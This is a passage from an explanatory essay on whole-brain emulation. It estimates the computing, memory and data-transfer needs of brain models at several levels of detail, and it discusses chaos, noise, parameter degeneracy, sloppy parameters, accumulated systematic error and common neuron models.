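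The dates given by the two price trends also move further apart as the model becomes more detailed. Each tenfold increase in the computing required adds 2.7 more years on the commodity trend than on the supercomputer trend. The dates are 15 years apart for neuron populations, 43 for metabolites and 90 for single molecules. A forecaster who is unsure of the level of detail therefore also has to choose the price trend more carefully.

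Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation before mid-century if electrophysiological models were enough. With $1 million to spend, their conclusion holds only on the supercomputer trend, which gives 2033, and not on the commodity trend, which gives 2068. With $1 billion, the dates are 2022 and 2049, so it holds on both trends, although 2049 is barely before mid-century.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, but emulating a mouse brain instead brings the dates forward by only 11 or 19 years. Replacing an electrophysiological model of a human brain with a spiking model saves about as much time, if we use the corrected figure. On these estimates, an electrophysiological model of a mouse brain needs roughly the same computing speed as a spiking model of a human brain.

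### What 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs in 2026

In 2026, $1 million buys far less than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the amount it should have bought in 2019 on the supercomputer trend. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that such machines typically cost $600 million. At that price, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs about $345 million.

Renting gives a similar result. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs up to 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and rents for around $2 an hour. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 15,000 of them, so $1 million lasts roughly 33 hours. The H100 also has circuits that multiply large tables of numbers about fifteen times faster, at lower precision. These suit AI models better than brain models, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so most entries in a table of connections would be zero. Even if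 a brain model could use these circuits fully, $1 million would last only about three weeks.

The supercomputer trend was too optimistic from the start. Sandberg and Bostrom support their 2008 date for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a footnote about Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that had just reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵. But Roadrunner cost roughly $100 million, a hundred times their budget of $1 million. El Capitan, which arrived 16 years later, delivers about 170 times as much speed per dollar. That is a tenfold gain every seven years or so, close to the commodity trend's 6.4 years. At El Capitan's price per FLOP/s, $1 million buys almost exactly what the commodity trend implies for 2026, about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

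Prices also vary a lot between machines of the same date. In 2020, Carlsmith listed a V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for $1 billion. At those prices, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost $100 million with V100s and $2.5 billion with Fugaku. This comparison overstates the gap, because Fugaku's price covers a complete machine and its development, and its rating is for more precise arithmetic. Still, a forecaster who used one price instead of the other would shift the forecast date by five to nine years.

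These differences matter less than the level of detail. Even the 25-fold gap between the V100 and Fugaku is much smaller than the millionfold gap between a spiking network and a model that includes metabolites.

### Five compartments or ten thousand

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain", and cost two scenarios as reference points.

The simpler scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons whose voltage leaks away between incoming signals and resets after each spike. Updating each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Each signal arriving at a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

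The second scenario, which Zanichelli and colleagues call "moderately complex", divides each neuron into five compartments. In each compartment the model solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. Successive spikes in a burst can therefore have less and less effect on the receiving cell.

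Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so neither model could form new memories. Both also omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. According to the review, a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. The review's estimates cover only the cost of running a finished model. Fitting the model to experimental data could also take a great deal of computing, but the review found too little evidence to estimate how much.

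Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a modern graphics processor (GPU) could run the brain of a worm or a fly, while a mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a large cluster, but systems like Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 H100 GPUs, could run it. On the companion website, they put the requirement at about 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse and 10¹⁹ for a human.

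Readers can check the human figure using the review's data files, which list 3.45 million operations a second for each five-compartment neuron and 80,000 for each Tsodyks-Markram synapse. The model updates both every tenth of a millisecond, so a synapse takes only eight operations at each step.

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

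The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is consistent with the website's rounded figure. The cost per neuron is also plausible, since it works out to 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, within the review's range of a few hundred to well over a thousand.

The roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology is 10²² FLOP/s, about 700 times higher than the review's, although both models divide neurons into compartments and calculate the currents in each. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, which is more than 2,000 times as many as in the review's scenario. Their total also implies ten million operations a second for each compartment, about 14 times the review's figure. Together, these differences would make the review's estimate about 34,000 times lower, but that estimate also includes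 a separate count for synapses, which raises it from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Choosing electrophysiology as the level of detail does not determine how much computing an emulation needs, because the number of compartments per neuron can still vary. Going from five compartments to ten thousand adds about 11 years to the forecast on the supercomputer trend and 18 on the commodity trend, nearly as much as going from electrophysiology to metabolites.

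In the review's scenario, synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic, so replacing the five-compartment neurons with the simplest possible ones would save at most 2%. This may be why Schons gives about the same figure, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for a human model made of the simplest neurons. Giving each neuron 500 compartments instead of five would multiply the neurons' arithmetic by 100 but only about triple the total.

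### When memory and data transfer set the limit

A computer also has to store the model and move its data. Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be a smaller problem than processing. They assumed that most variables would take one byte and that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years.

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Date for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 50 | Already affordable in 2008 |
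| Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 |
| Metabolome | 10⁶ | 2029 |
| Proteome | 10⁷ | 2034 |
| States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 |
| Distribution of complexes | 10⁹ | 2043 |
| Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 |

By these figures, an electrophysiological simulation needs only a quarter more memory than a spiking network, but at least a thousand times as much computation. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that storing a detailed model of every neuron looked feasible, and that running it fast enough was the more serious problem.

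Since then, processors have improved much faster than memory, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, the rate at which chips can read their memory 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they exchange data with one another 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to growth of about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory access and 29-fold for the links between chips.

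Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 41 trillion FLOP/s. El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory (5,400 terabytes), or about one eightieth as much per FLOP/s.

The review's five-compartment scenario shows why this is a problem for brain models. Suppose each of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses needs four 32-bit variables, or 16 bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3 terabytes a second from it.

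- Storing the synapses takes 2.7 petabytes, or the memory of about 34,000 H100s.
- Performing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second takes about 210,000 H100s at their full 32-bit speed.
- Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second, which takes about nine million H100s.

A processor needs only eight operations to update a synapse, but it first has to fetch 16 bytes from memory, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Programmers can reduce this traffic by keeping some data close to the processor for several steps, but they would have to cut it more than fortyfold before arithmetic became the limit. This count leaves out messages between neurons on different chips. Schons estimates that a model of the human brain would need 20,000 GPUs and one to three petabytes of memory, and expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

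One way to reduce the computation is event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the variables of a simple synapse decay along a known curve, so the computer can skip thousands of steps and calculate the current value directly. If neurons fire once a second on average and each update takes 100 operations, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 1.36 × 10¹⁹. Memory traffic also falls steeply.

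Zanichelli and colleagues say that event-driven simulation reduces the total computation by several orders of magnitude, even with five-compartment neurons. That estimate looks too high. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so the computer still has to update them at every step, which alone takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By the review's own figures for each neuron and synapse, the total cannot fall by more than a factor of about 47. The gain also shrinks in densely connected networks with high firing rates, because keeping track of so many events takes time.

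Event-driven simulation also makes the amount of computation depend more on the detail inside neurons. The synapses then need little arithmetic and the neurons account for nearly all of the total, so going from five compartments per neuron to 500 multiplies it by almost 100 instead of three. Event-driven simulation hardly changes the memory requirement, because the computer must store every synapse whether or not it is in use. With five compartments, memory then becomes the main limit, and a faster processor would not help without more memory.

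### Matching the brain's abilities

Carlsmith's estimates are much lower. He thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match human performance, given suitable software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

His mechanistic method asks how much computing it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. He finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. This range assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and that the model needs 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. The roadmap's factors for a spiking network give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s from a similar number of synapses, mainly because the model updates each synapse a thousand times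 a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. If a program does the job of 1% of the brain, the whole brain might need about 100 times as much computing as that program. Carlsmith applies this method to the retina and the visual cortex, but he gives the estimates less weight because existing programs may not fully replicate what those regions do, it is unclear what all of the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

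The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. According to Landauer's principle, a physical system at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit of information it erases. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Turning this into a bound on computing requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to replace its work. Carlsmith does not think the method is conclusive, but he doubts that the true requirement exceeds its bounds.

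The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel within the brain as evidence of how much it computes. Carlsmith discussed the method only briefly and did not vet the resulting estimates.

His probabilities are personal degrees of confidence, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to use all its arithmetic, so his figures don't show which actual machines would be adequate.

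Even if Carlsmith's estimates are right, we can't use them as estimates of how much computing an emulation would need. Two people can do a job equally well but have different memories and temperaments. A model built to match their performance may leave out anything that doesn't affect the job, but an emulation of either person has to keep that person's memories and temperament.

A successful emulation of a person could do what that person can do, so it must need at least as much computing as whichever program with the same abilities needs the least. But Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computing would be enough for such a program, which may be more than the minimum, so it is not a strict lower bound on the computing needed for emulation.

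Landauer's principle has been used to limit how much computation a brain could do on its 20 watts, but a detailed simulation of the brain could need far more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of single molecules, because the simulation would have to calculate every molecular movement, which in a real brain happens without any calculation. If the argument from Landauer's principle is sound, a program using far less computation could do the brain's information processing. But the argument does not show how to write that program, or whether it would preserve a particular person's memories.

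Treating Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the computing power needed for emulation would also make the hardware look very cheap, since ten V100s supplied that much for about $100,000 in 2020.

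## How much error can a brain simulation contain?

No model's numbers will be exactly right at any level of detail. Making them more accurate takes more computing, better measurements or both. How accurate an emulation needs to be depends partly on whether the errors are in its state or its parameters.

The state of a brain simulation is everything that changes from moment to moment, such as the voltage of each neuron. The parameters are what stays fixed or changes slowly, such as the density of ion channels in a patch of membrane or the strength of a synapse. In a weather model, the state includes this morning's temperatures, and the parameters include how much sunlight the ground absorbs. If one of this morning's temperatures is wrong, the forecast for a particular day next month will be wrong too, but the model's typical July will not change. An error in the absorption will make every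 July too hot or too cold.

### Chaos and the limits of precision

In a chaotic system, small differences in state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. An example is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the whole-number part and repeat. The first step turns 0.271828182 into 0.71828182, and 0.271828183 into 0.71828183. After eight steps the results are 0.2 and 0.3, so a difference of one billionth has grown to a tenth.

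This example also shows why errors in parameters differ from errors in starting values. For almost any starting number with endless digits, the long-run average of the results is 0.5, so an error in the starting number doesn't affect the average. But if a modeller gets the rule slightly wrong and multiplies every result by 0.9, the long-run average falls to 0.45, however accurate the starting number was.

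No model of a chaotic brain could meet Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of simulation, because any initial difference eventually grows past the fixed tolerance that the definition allows. They note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic.

Extra precision delays this failure only briefly. If an error starts at size E₀ and grows e-fold (about 2.7 times) in every interval τ, then after time t its size is

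E(t) = E₀ × exp(t / τ).

The error therefore becomes large (of size 1) after a time τ × ln(1 / E₀). If τ were 10 milliseconds, each extra decimal digit of accuracy would delay this by 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 milliseconds.

| Starting error | Time until the error is large |
|---|---|
| One part in 10³ | 0.07 seconds |
| One part in 10¹² | 0.28 seconds |
| One part in 10¹⁶ | 0.37 seconds |
| One part in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 seconds |

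The third row shows roughly the precision of an ordinary 64-bit number. Tracking a brain for one minute would take about 2,600 digits, and no instrument could measure a neuron's voltage to even a tiny fraction of that many digits. The growth rate in a living brain may be higher or lower than in this example, but a rate ten times lower would still require 260 digits.

### What one extra spike does

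London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how strongly a living brain amplifies a small disturbance. They recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, which receives signals from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They also detected a rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network after a single spike.

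If each of those 28 spikes caused another 28, and so on, the third round would have about 22,000 extra spikes. Activity in the cortex does not normally grow like this, because inhibitory neurons limit the total. But the pattern of activity can still change even when the total hardly does.

London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, which they call pure noise. A brain this noisy could compute reliably if it used a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period carries the information, rather than their exact timing. It could also use large, fast voltage changes that stand out from the noise, but these were very rare in the recordings, so London and colleagues think cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

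A single neuron's spikes can also change what an animal does. In Houweling and Brecht's 2008 experiment, rats first learned to respond when a weak current stimulated their barrel cortex. The experimenters then used a fine glass pipette to make one neuron fire, and compared the rats' responses with those on trials without stimulation. According to *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019), about 14 spikes in one neuron led to a detectable sensation in about 5% of trials. Stimulating probable excitatory neurons had weak effects, while stimulating probable inhibitory neurons had much stronger ones.

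The effect depends on where the neuron is. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* tries to reproduce these results. It notes that single-cell experiments found a weak but statistically significant behavioural response in barrel cortex and none in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex.

The effect of the extra spikes on nearby neurons is less clear. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 neurons in two anaesthetised rats while recording from 630 nearby units. The firing rates of 50 units changed significantly, compared with about 32 expected by chance, and average firing fell slightly. By contrast, *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that spikes in a single neuron in awake mice rapidly produced widespread responses that were excitatory on balance. The difference in brain state might explain the disagreement, and Knauer and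 Stüttgen describe their results as preliminary.

Given these experiments, we can't expect an emulation to make all the same decisions as the original. If a dozen spikes can sometimes change whether a rat responds to a faint sensation, small differences between a person's brain and its emulation will sooner or later lead to different choices. Two initially identical copies of the biological brain would also come to make different choices, because their random noise would differ.

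### The brain's own noise as a standard

Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original. They suggest one possible definition of this softer standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) studied how much of this noise comes from the cells and how much from their network, using a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model included several sources of randomness, and the most important was the synapses. A synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike reaches it. For one common type of cortical neuron, the paper cites estimates that release succeeds about half the time in a slice of brain tissue and about one time in ten in a living animal.

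Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of the model and ran it forward twice, changing only the random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they would in unrelated runs. They then used the same random numbers in both runs but added one spike to one neuron in one of them. The two runs diverged more slowly but ended up roughly as far apart. Even a tiny current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had this effect.

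In another test, each neuron received a recording of the spikes it had received earlier, so changes in one neuron could not affect another. An extra spike then made only a small, brief difference. The growth of errors therefore came from the connections between neurons, and a test on isolated neurons would have missed it.

Although the detailed activity diverged quickly, each neuron fired a fairly consistent number of spikes in a second. For most neurons, this number varied much less between runs than it would have if spikes had occurred independently at random. A model can therefore get individual spikes wrong and still reproduce firing rates and their normal variation.

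A coarse population model might be good enough if the softer standard required only the right firing rates. But Nolte and colleagues also gave their model a realistic input, based on spikes that other researchers had recorded in the thalamus while moving a rat's whiskers. Some neurons then fired at the same moments in every run, to within a millisecond, despite the random synapses. Most neurons were this reliable only when they could also respond to the rest of the network, so the connections that amplified random differences also helped to spread a precisely timed signal.

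This result comes from a simulation, but there is experimental evidence that some cortical activity is precise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they felt for objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes in the neurons they studied came in brief periods after a touch, on a timescale of milliseconds. The responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. (Some variation is unavoidable because a neuron cannot fire half a spike. If it averages 1.5 spikes per touch, it must sometimes fire one and sometimes two.)

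A modeller therefore can't apply one error tolerance to the whole brain. An error that would go unnoticed in spontaneous activity might spoil the response to a touch, and some circuits are much less noisy than others.

The standard is looser, though, where the brain is noisy. Nolte and colleagues found that an additional source of random voltage changes made their network diverge faster than synaptic noise already did only if the changes exceeded about 1 millivolt. If a random process inside the neuron moves the voltage by only a tenth of that, a model of spontaneous activity could probably leave it out. This matters for a cost estimate because simulating the random opening of every ion channel would take far more computation than using an average current.

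### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Real brains also tolerate large differences in their parameters. Neuroscientists know this best from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order every second or two.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a circuit's parameters have to be set to produce this rhythm. They built a simplified circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage. They also chose five or six versions of each neuron, with different densities of ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible combinations.

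About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They counted a rhythm as natural if every measurement was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

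The successful circuits differed widely. All 150 combinations of the model neurons could produce a natural rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses worked at every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, was almost always weak in the successful circuits, as it is in the animals.

These criteria allow a lot of variation, since a natural cycle could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. So Prinz and colleagues also chose three example circuits, with a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for circuits whose 15 measurements were all within 10% of those of one example. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Within each group, most synapses still varied over the whole range.

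Biologists call it degeneracy when different combinations of parameters produce the same behaviour. It also appears in models built from much simpler units. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that in one set of circuits with closely matched pyloric rhythms, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their permitted range.

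A combination of parameters that works in a model may not occur in any lobster. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examines the conclusion in light of their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the density of a given channel in the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals. That variation is substantial, but smaller than the hundredfold range of synaptic strengths that worked in the models.

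The figure of 2.2% may also make success look easier than it is, because Prinz and colleagues used model neurons whose activity already resembled that of the real cells. They picked these from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a harder search in a related model, with 31 channel and synapse strengths and 24 numbers for how the model responds to temperature. Finding a working combination at random was virtually impossible.

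### Why parameters cannot vary independently

Despite degeneracy, a modeller can't safely assume that most parameters don't matter and use a typical value for each. *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002) demonstrates this with a model of a single neuron that had five kinds of voltage-sensitive channel. The researchers varied the amount of each kind at random and kept the versions that fired exactly one spike at the peak of each slow rise in voltage. When they built a neuron with the average of the successful values, it fired three spikes each time.

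Averaging failed because the successful combinations formed a curved region that did not contain its own average. For example, suppose a neuron has two parameters, a and b, and works only if a × b is close to 9. It works at (1, 9) and (9, 1), but fails at their average, (5, 5), where the product is 25.

This is a practical problem for emulation because nobody can measure every channel in every neuron. A modeller would naturally average measurements from many cells of the same type, perhaps in different animals. Even if each average were accurate, the resulting neuron could behave unlike any of the cells measured. Prinz and colleagues likewise conclude that a network's output depends on the correlated values of many parameters. A lobster's network with one unusually strong current may work normally because another current compensates for it.

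Mathematical modellers describe this pattern by saying that a model's parameters are "sloppy". Start from a set of parameters that reproduces the desired behaviour, and let M be the mismatch that appears when the parameters change. For small changes, we can choose combinations of parameters so that

M ≈ ½ (k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + k₃d₃² + …),

where each d is the distance moved along one combination and each k measures how sensitive the behaviour is to it. In a sloppy model the values of k differ enormously. If k₁ is a million times k₂, the model can move a thousand times further along the second combination than along the first for the same mismatch.

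For example, suppose a neuron's behaviour depends mainly on an inward current minus an outward current. Increasing both by the same amount has almost no effect, so their sum is sloppy, but their difference needs to be accurate. Measuring both currents with a 10% error might therefore give a useless model, while a much larger error in their sum would do no harm if the difference were right.

Instead of measuring each parameter, a modeller can sometimes adjust them together until the model reproduces recorded activity. This helps to get the sensitive combinations of parameters right but leaves the sloppy ones largely undetermined, because the recordings contain hardly any information about them.

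### Models that agree until something disturbs them

Whether a combination of parameters is sloppy depends on the conditions. For example, one version of the neuron with opposing currents might have an inward current of 5 and an outward current of 3, and another might have 50 and 48. The net current at the initial temperature is 2 in both, so recordings at that temperature would not distinguish them. But if warming the neurons increases the inward current by 10% and leaves the outward current unchanged, the net current rises to 2.5 in the first and 7 in the second.

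Models of real circuits contain differences of this kind. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features, so many different circuits must produce the same output. It calls the hidden differences "cryptic" variability and notes that disturbing the circuits can reveal them. For example, injecting current into a rhythmic network can shift the timing of its neurons in ways that depend on their connection strengths.

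Temperature is a natural test because crabs are cold-blooded. When a crab warms by 15°C, its pyloric rhythm becomes two to three times faster, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and at the same relative points in the cycle. The pattern holds even though different channels and synapses respond to warming at different rates.

*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* selected 36 models with a suitable rhythm at 10°C, then searched for temperature sensitivities that would preserve each one's rhythm as it warmed. It found that temperature compensation was possible in the model circuit. The need to search for these sensitivities suggests that the right rhythm at 10°C did not guarantee the right rhythm at 25°C. A modeller who matched the crab's circuit at one temperature and guessed its temperature sensitivities would probably have a model that failed in warm water.

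Circuits can tolerate changes in some parameters better than in others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a test on 100 pyloric models with different parameters and similar outputs. Their rhythms survived changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' ion channels. If this holds more widely, it makes emulation harder, because electron microscope images show synapses much better than channels. But the finding is about rhythms, and a memory may depend much more than a rhythm does on the strengths of particular synapses.

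So an emulation that matches a brain's resting activity could still differ from it during a fever, after a sleepless night or on a drug. Prinz and colleagues point out that the pyloric circuit produces many different patterns in response to different chemical signals, and that requiring the models to reproduce these responses too could rule out many of the 452,516 models. Each further condition a model must satisfy gives its builders more evidence about its parameters but leaves less room for error.

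### Small errors that learning can accumulate

The softer standard works well for random errors but less well for systematic errors, which always push in the same direction and so can add up even when each is much smaller than the noise.

Suppose that each time a synapse changes during learning, the model gets the size of the change wrong by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit plus a systematic error of 0.05 units. After n changes, the random errors have partly cancelled and typically amount to √n units, while the systematic errors have added up to 0.05 × n units.

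| Changes to the synapse | Typical random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 |

After a single change, the systematic error is a twentieth of the noise, and an experimenter would struggle to detect it. After 400 changes the two are equal, and after 10,000 the systematic error is five times larger than the noise.

Systematic errors can come from the computer as well as from the biology. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes several. For example, if the time-step is too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments may fire together, creating artificial synchrony across the network. Since learning often depends on which neurons fire together, the model could keep strengthening the wrong synapses. Shortening the time-step reduces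 the problem, but halving it typically doubles the computation.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Linssen and Koene note that some models store numbers with only 8 bits, which saves a lot of memory when there are trillions of synapses. Eight bits allow 256 values, so a voltage range of 100 millivolts would have steps of about 0.4 millivolts. Steps of this size can cause a systematic error, even though they are much smaller than the several millivolts of noise. If a steady input should raise the voltage by 0.1 millivolts at each time-step, the computer rounds the increase to zero every time, and the voltage never moves. A programmer could avoid this by rounding up at random about a quarter of the time, which replaces the systematic error with noise.

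Mistakes in the wiring can be systematic too. Linssen and Koene mention that manual checks of a map of a fruit-fly larva's brain suggested some connections were missing. They warn that even if such errors are rare, their combined effect may matter, and that in a human emulation they could erase or distort memories. The harm would depend on which connections were missed. If the mapping software missed them at random, the remaining ones might preserve most memories, but if it regularly missed the thinnest branches, it could weaken one kind of connection throughout the brain.

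Biological neurons can limit drift by adjusting their channels and synapses to bring their activity back towards a target. An emulation could include this process, which is called homeostatic plasticity. If the accumulated error in the example above shrank by 1% at each change, the systematic part would level off at 5 units and the random part at about 7. But restoring a neuron's average activity doesn't restore the synapses that stored a memory. For instance, multiplying the strengths of all a neuron's synapses by the same factor could correct its firing rate but leave the synapses' relative strengths wrong.

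No one knows how much a realistic brain model would drift. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it. They recommend a wide range of tests, from spike statistics to memory and personality, and suggest giving the first set immediately after the upload, before the person has had time to change in response to being uploaded. Tests at that point would be good at detecting errors in the scan, but they would miss drift that becomes visible only after thousands of learning events. By then, the person would also have changed through ordinary experience, and there would be no original brain to show how much of the change was normal.

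## What inside a neuron has to be simulated?

The longer an emulation has to stay accurate, the more of a neuron's interior it has to model. To reproduce one second of activity, a modeller can usually treat the strength of each synapse as constant. Over an afternoon of learning those strengths change, and over a few weeks the cell replaces most of the proteins that maintain them. A simplified model might therefore reproduce when a neuron fires but not how its synapses change with learning.

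| Process | Rough timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | Voltage and the number of open ion channels |
| Signals at synapses | 1 to 100 milliseconds | Currents through receptors |
| Neuromodulation | Seconds to hours | Concentrations of chemicals such as dopamine |
| Synaptic plasticity | Seconds to hours | Strengths of synapses |
| Gene expression | Minutes to days | Amounts of RNA and protein in the cell |
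| Rewiring | Hours to years | Which synapses exist |

### Point neurons and ion channels

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest model in common use, has a single variable, the voltage V:

τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I.

I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time the voltage V takes to leak most of the way back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the neuron rests at −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, and a steady current would eventually bring the voltage to −45. Each millisecond, the voltage covers about a twentieth of the remaining distance to −45, so the neuron fires roughly every 32 milliseconds.

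The Hodgkin-Huxley model produces spikes from the behaviour of ion channels instead of adding them by rule. Its main equation sums the currents through the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each g is the conductance when all the channels of that kind are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of the channels' gates that are open. A sodium channel conducts only if three m gates and one h gate are open, so if m is 0.9 and h is 0.6, about 44% of the sodium channels conduct. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and n rises, which ends the spike.

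*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) counts the operations various neuron models need. It also lists 20 ways real neurons respond to simple pulses of current, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under a steady input, or firing when an inhibitory input stops.

| Model | Time-step | Operations per step | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 4 | 4 |
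| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation (slows down under steady input) | 1 ms | 10 | 10 |
| Izhikevich's model | 1 ms | 13 | 13 |
| Wilson's model (polynomials in place of channel equations) | 0.25 ms | 45 | 180 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 300 times as many operations as the simplest model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, partly because its time-step is ten times shorter. Izhikevich says the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can produce only three of the 20 behaviours, and that nobody should use it except to prove mathematical results. The Hodgkin-Huxley model can produce all 20 with suitable parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in the cheaper of their two cost scenarios.

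So can his own model, which has two variables:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I and du/dt = a(bv − u).

Here v is the voltage and u is a slower recovery variable that pulls it back down. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the model resets it and increases u. Changing four parameters turns one type of neuron into another.

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time, because a model with few operations per step may need shorter steps to time its spikes accurately. Skocik and Long (2014) found that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models took about the same amount of computation when run with time-steps that gave accurate results.

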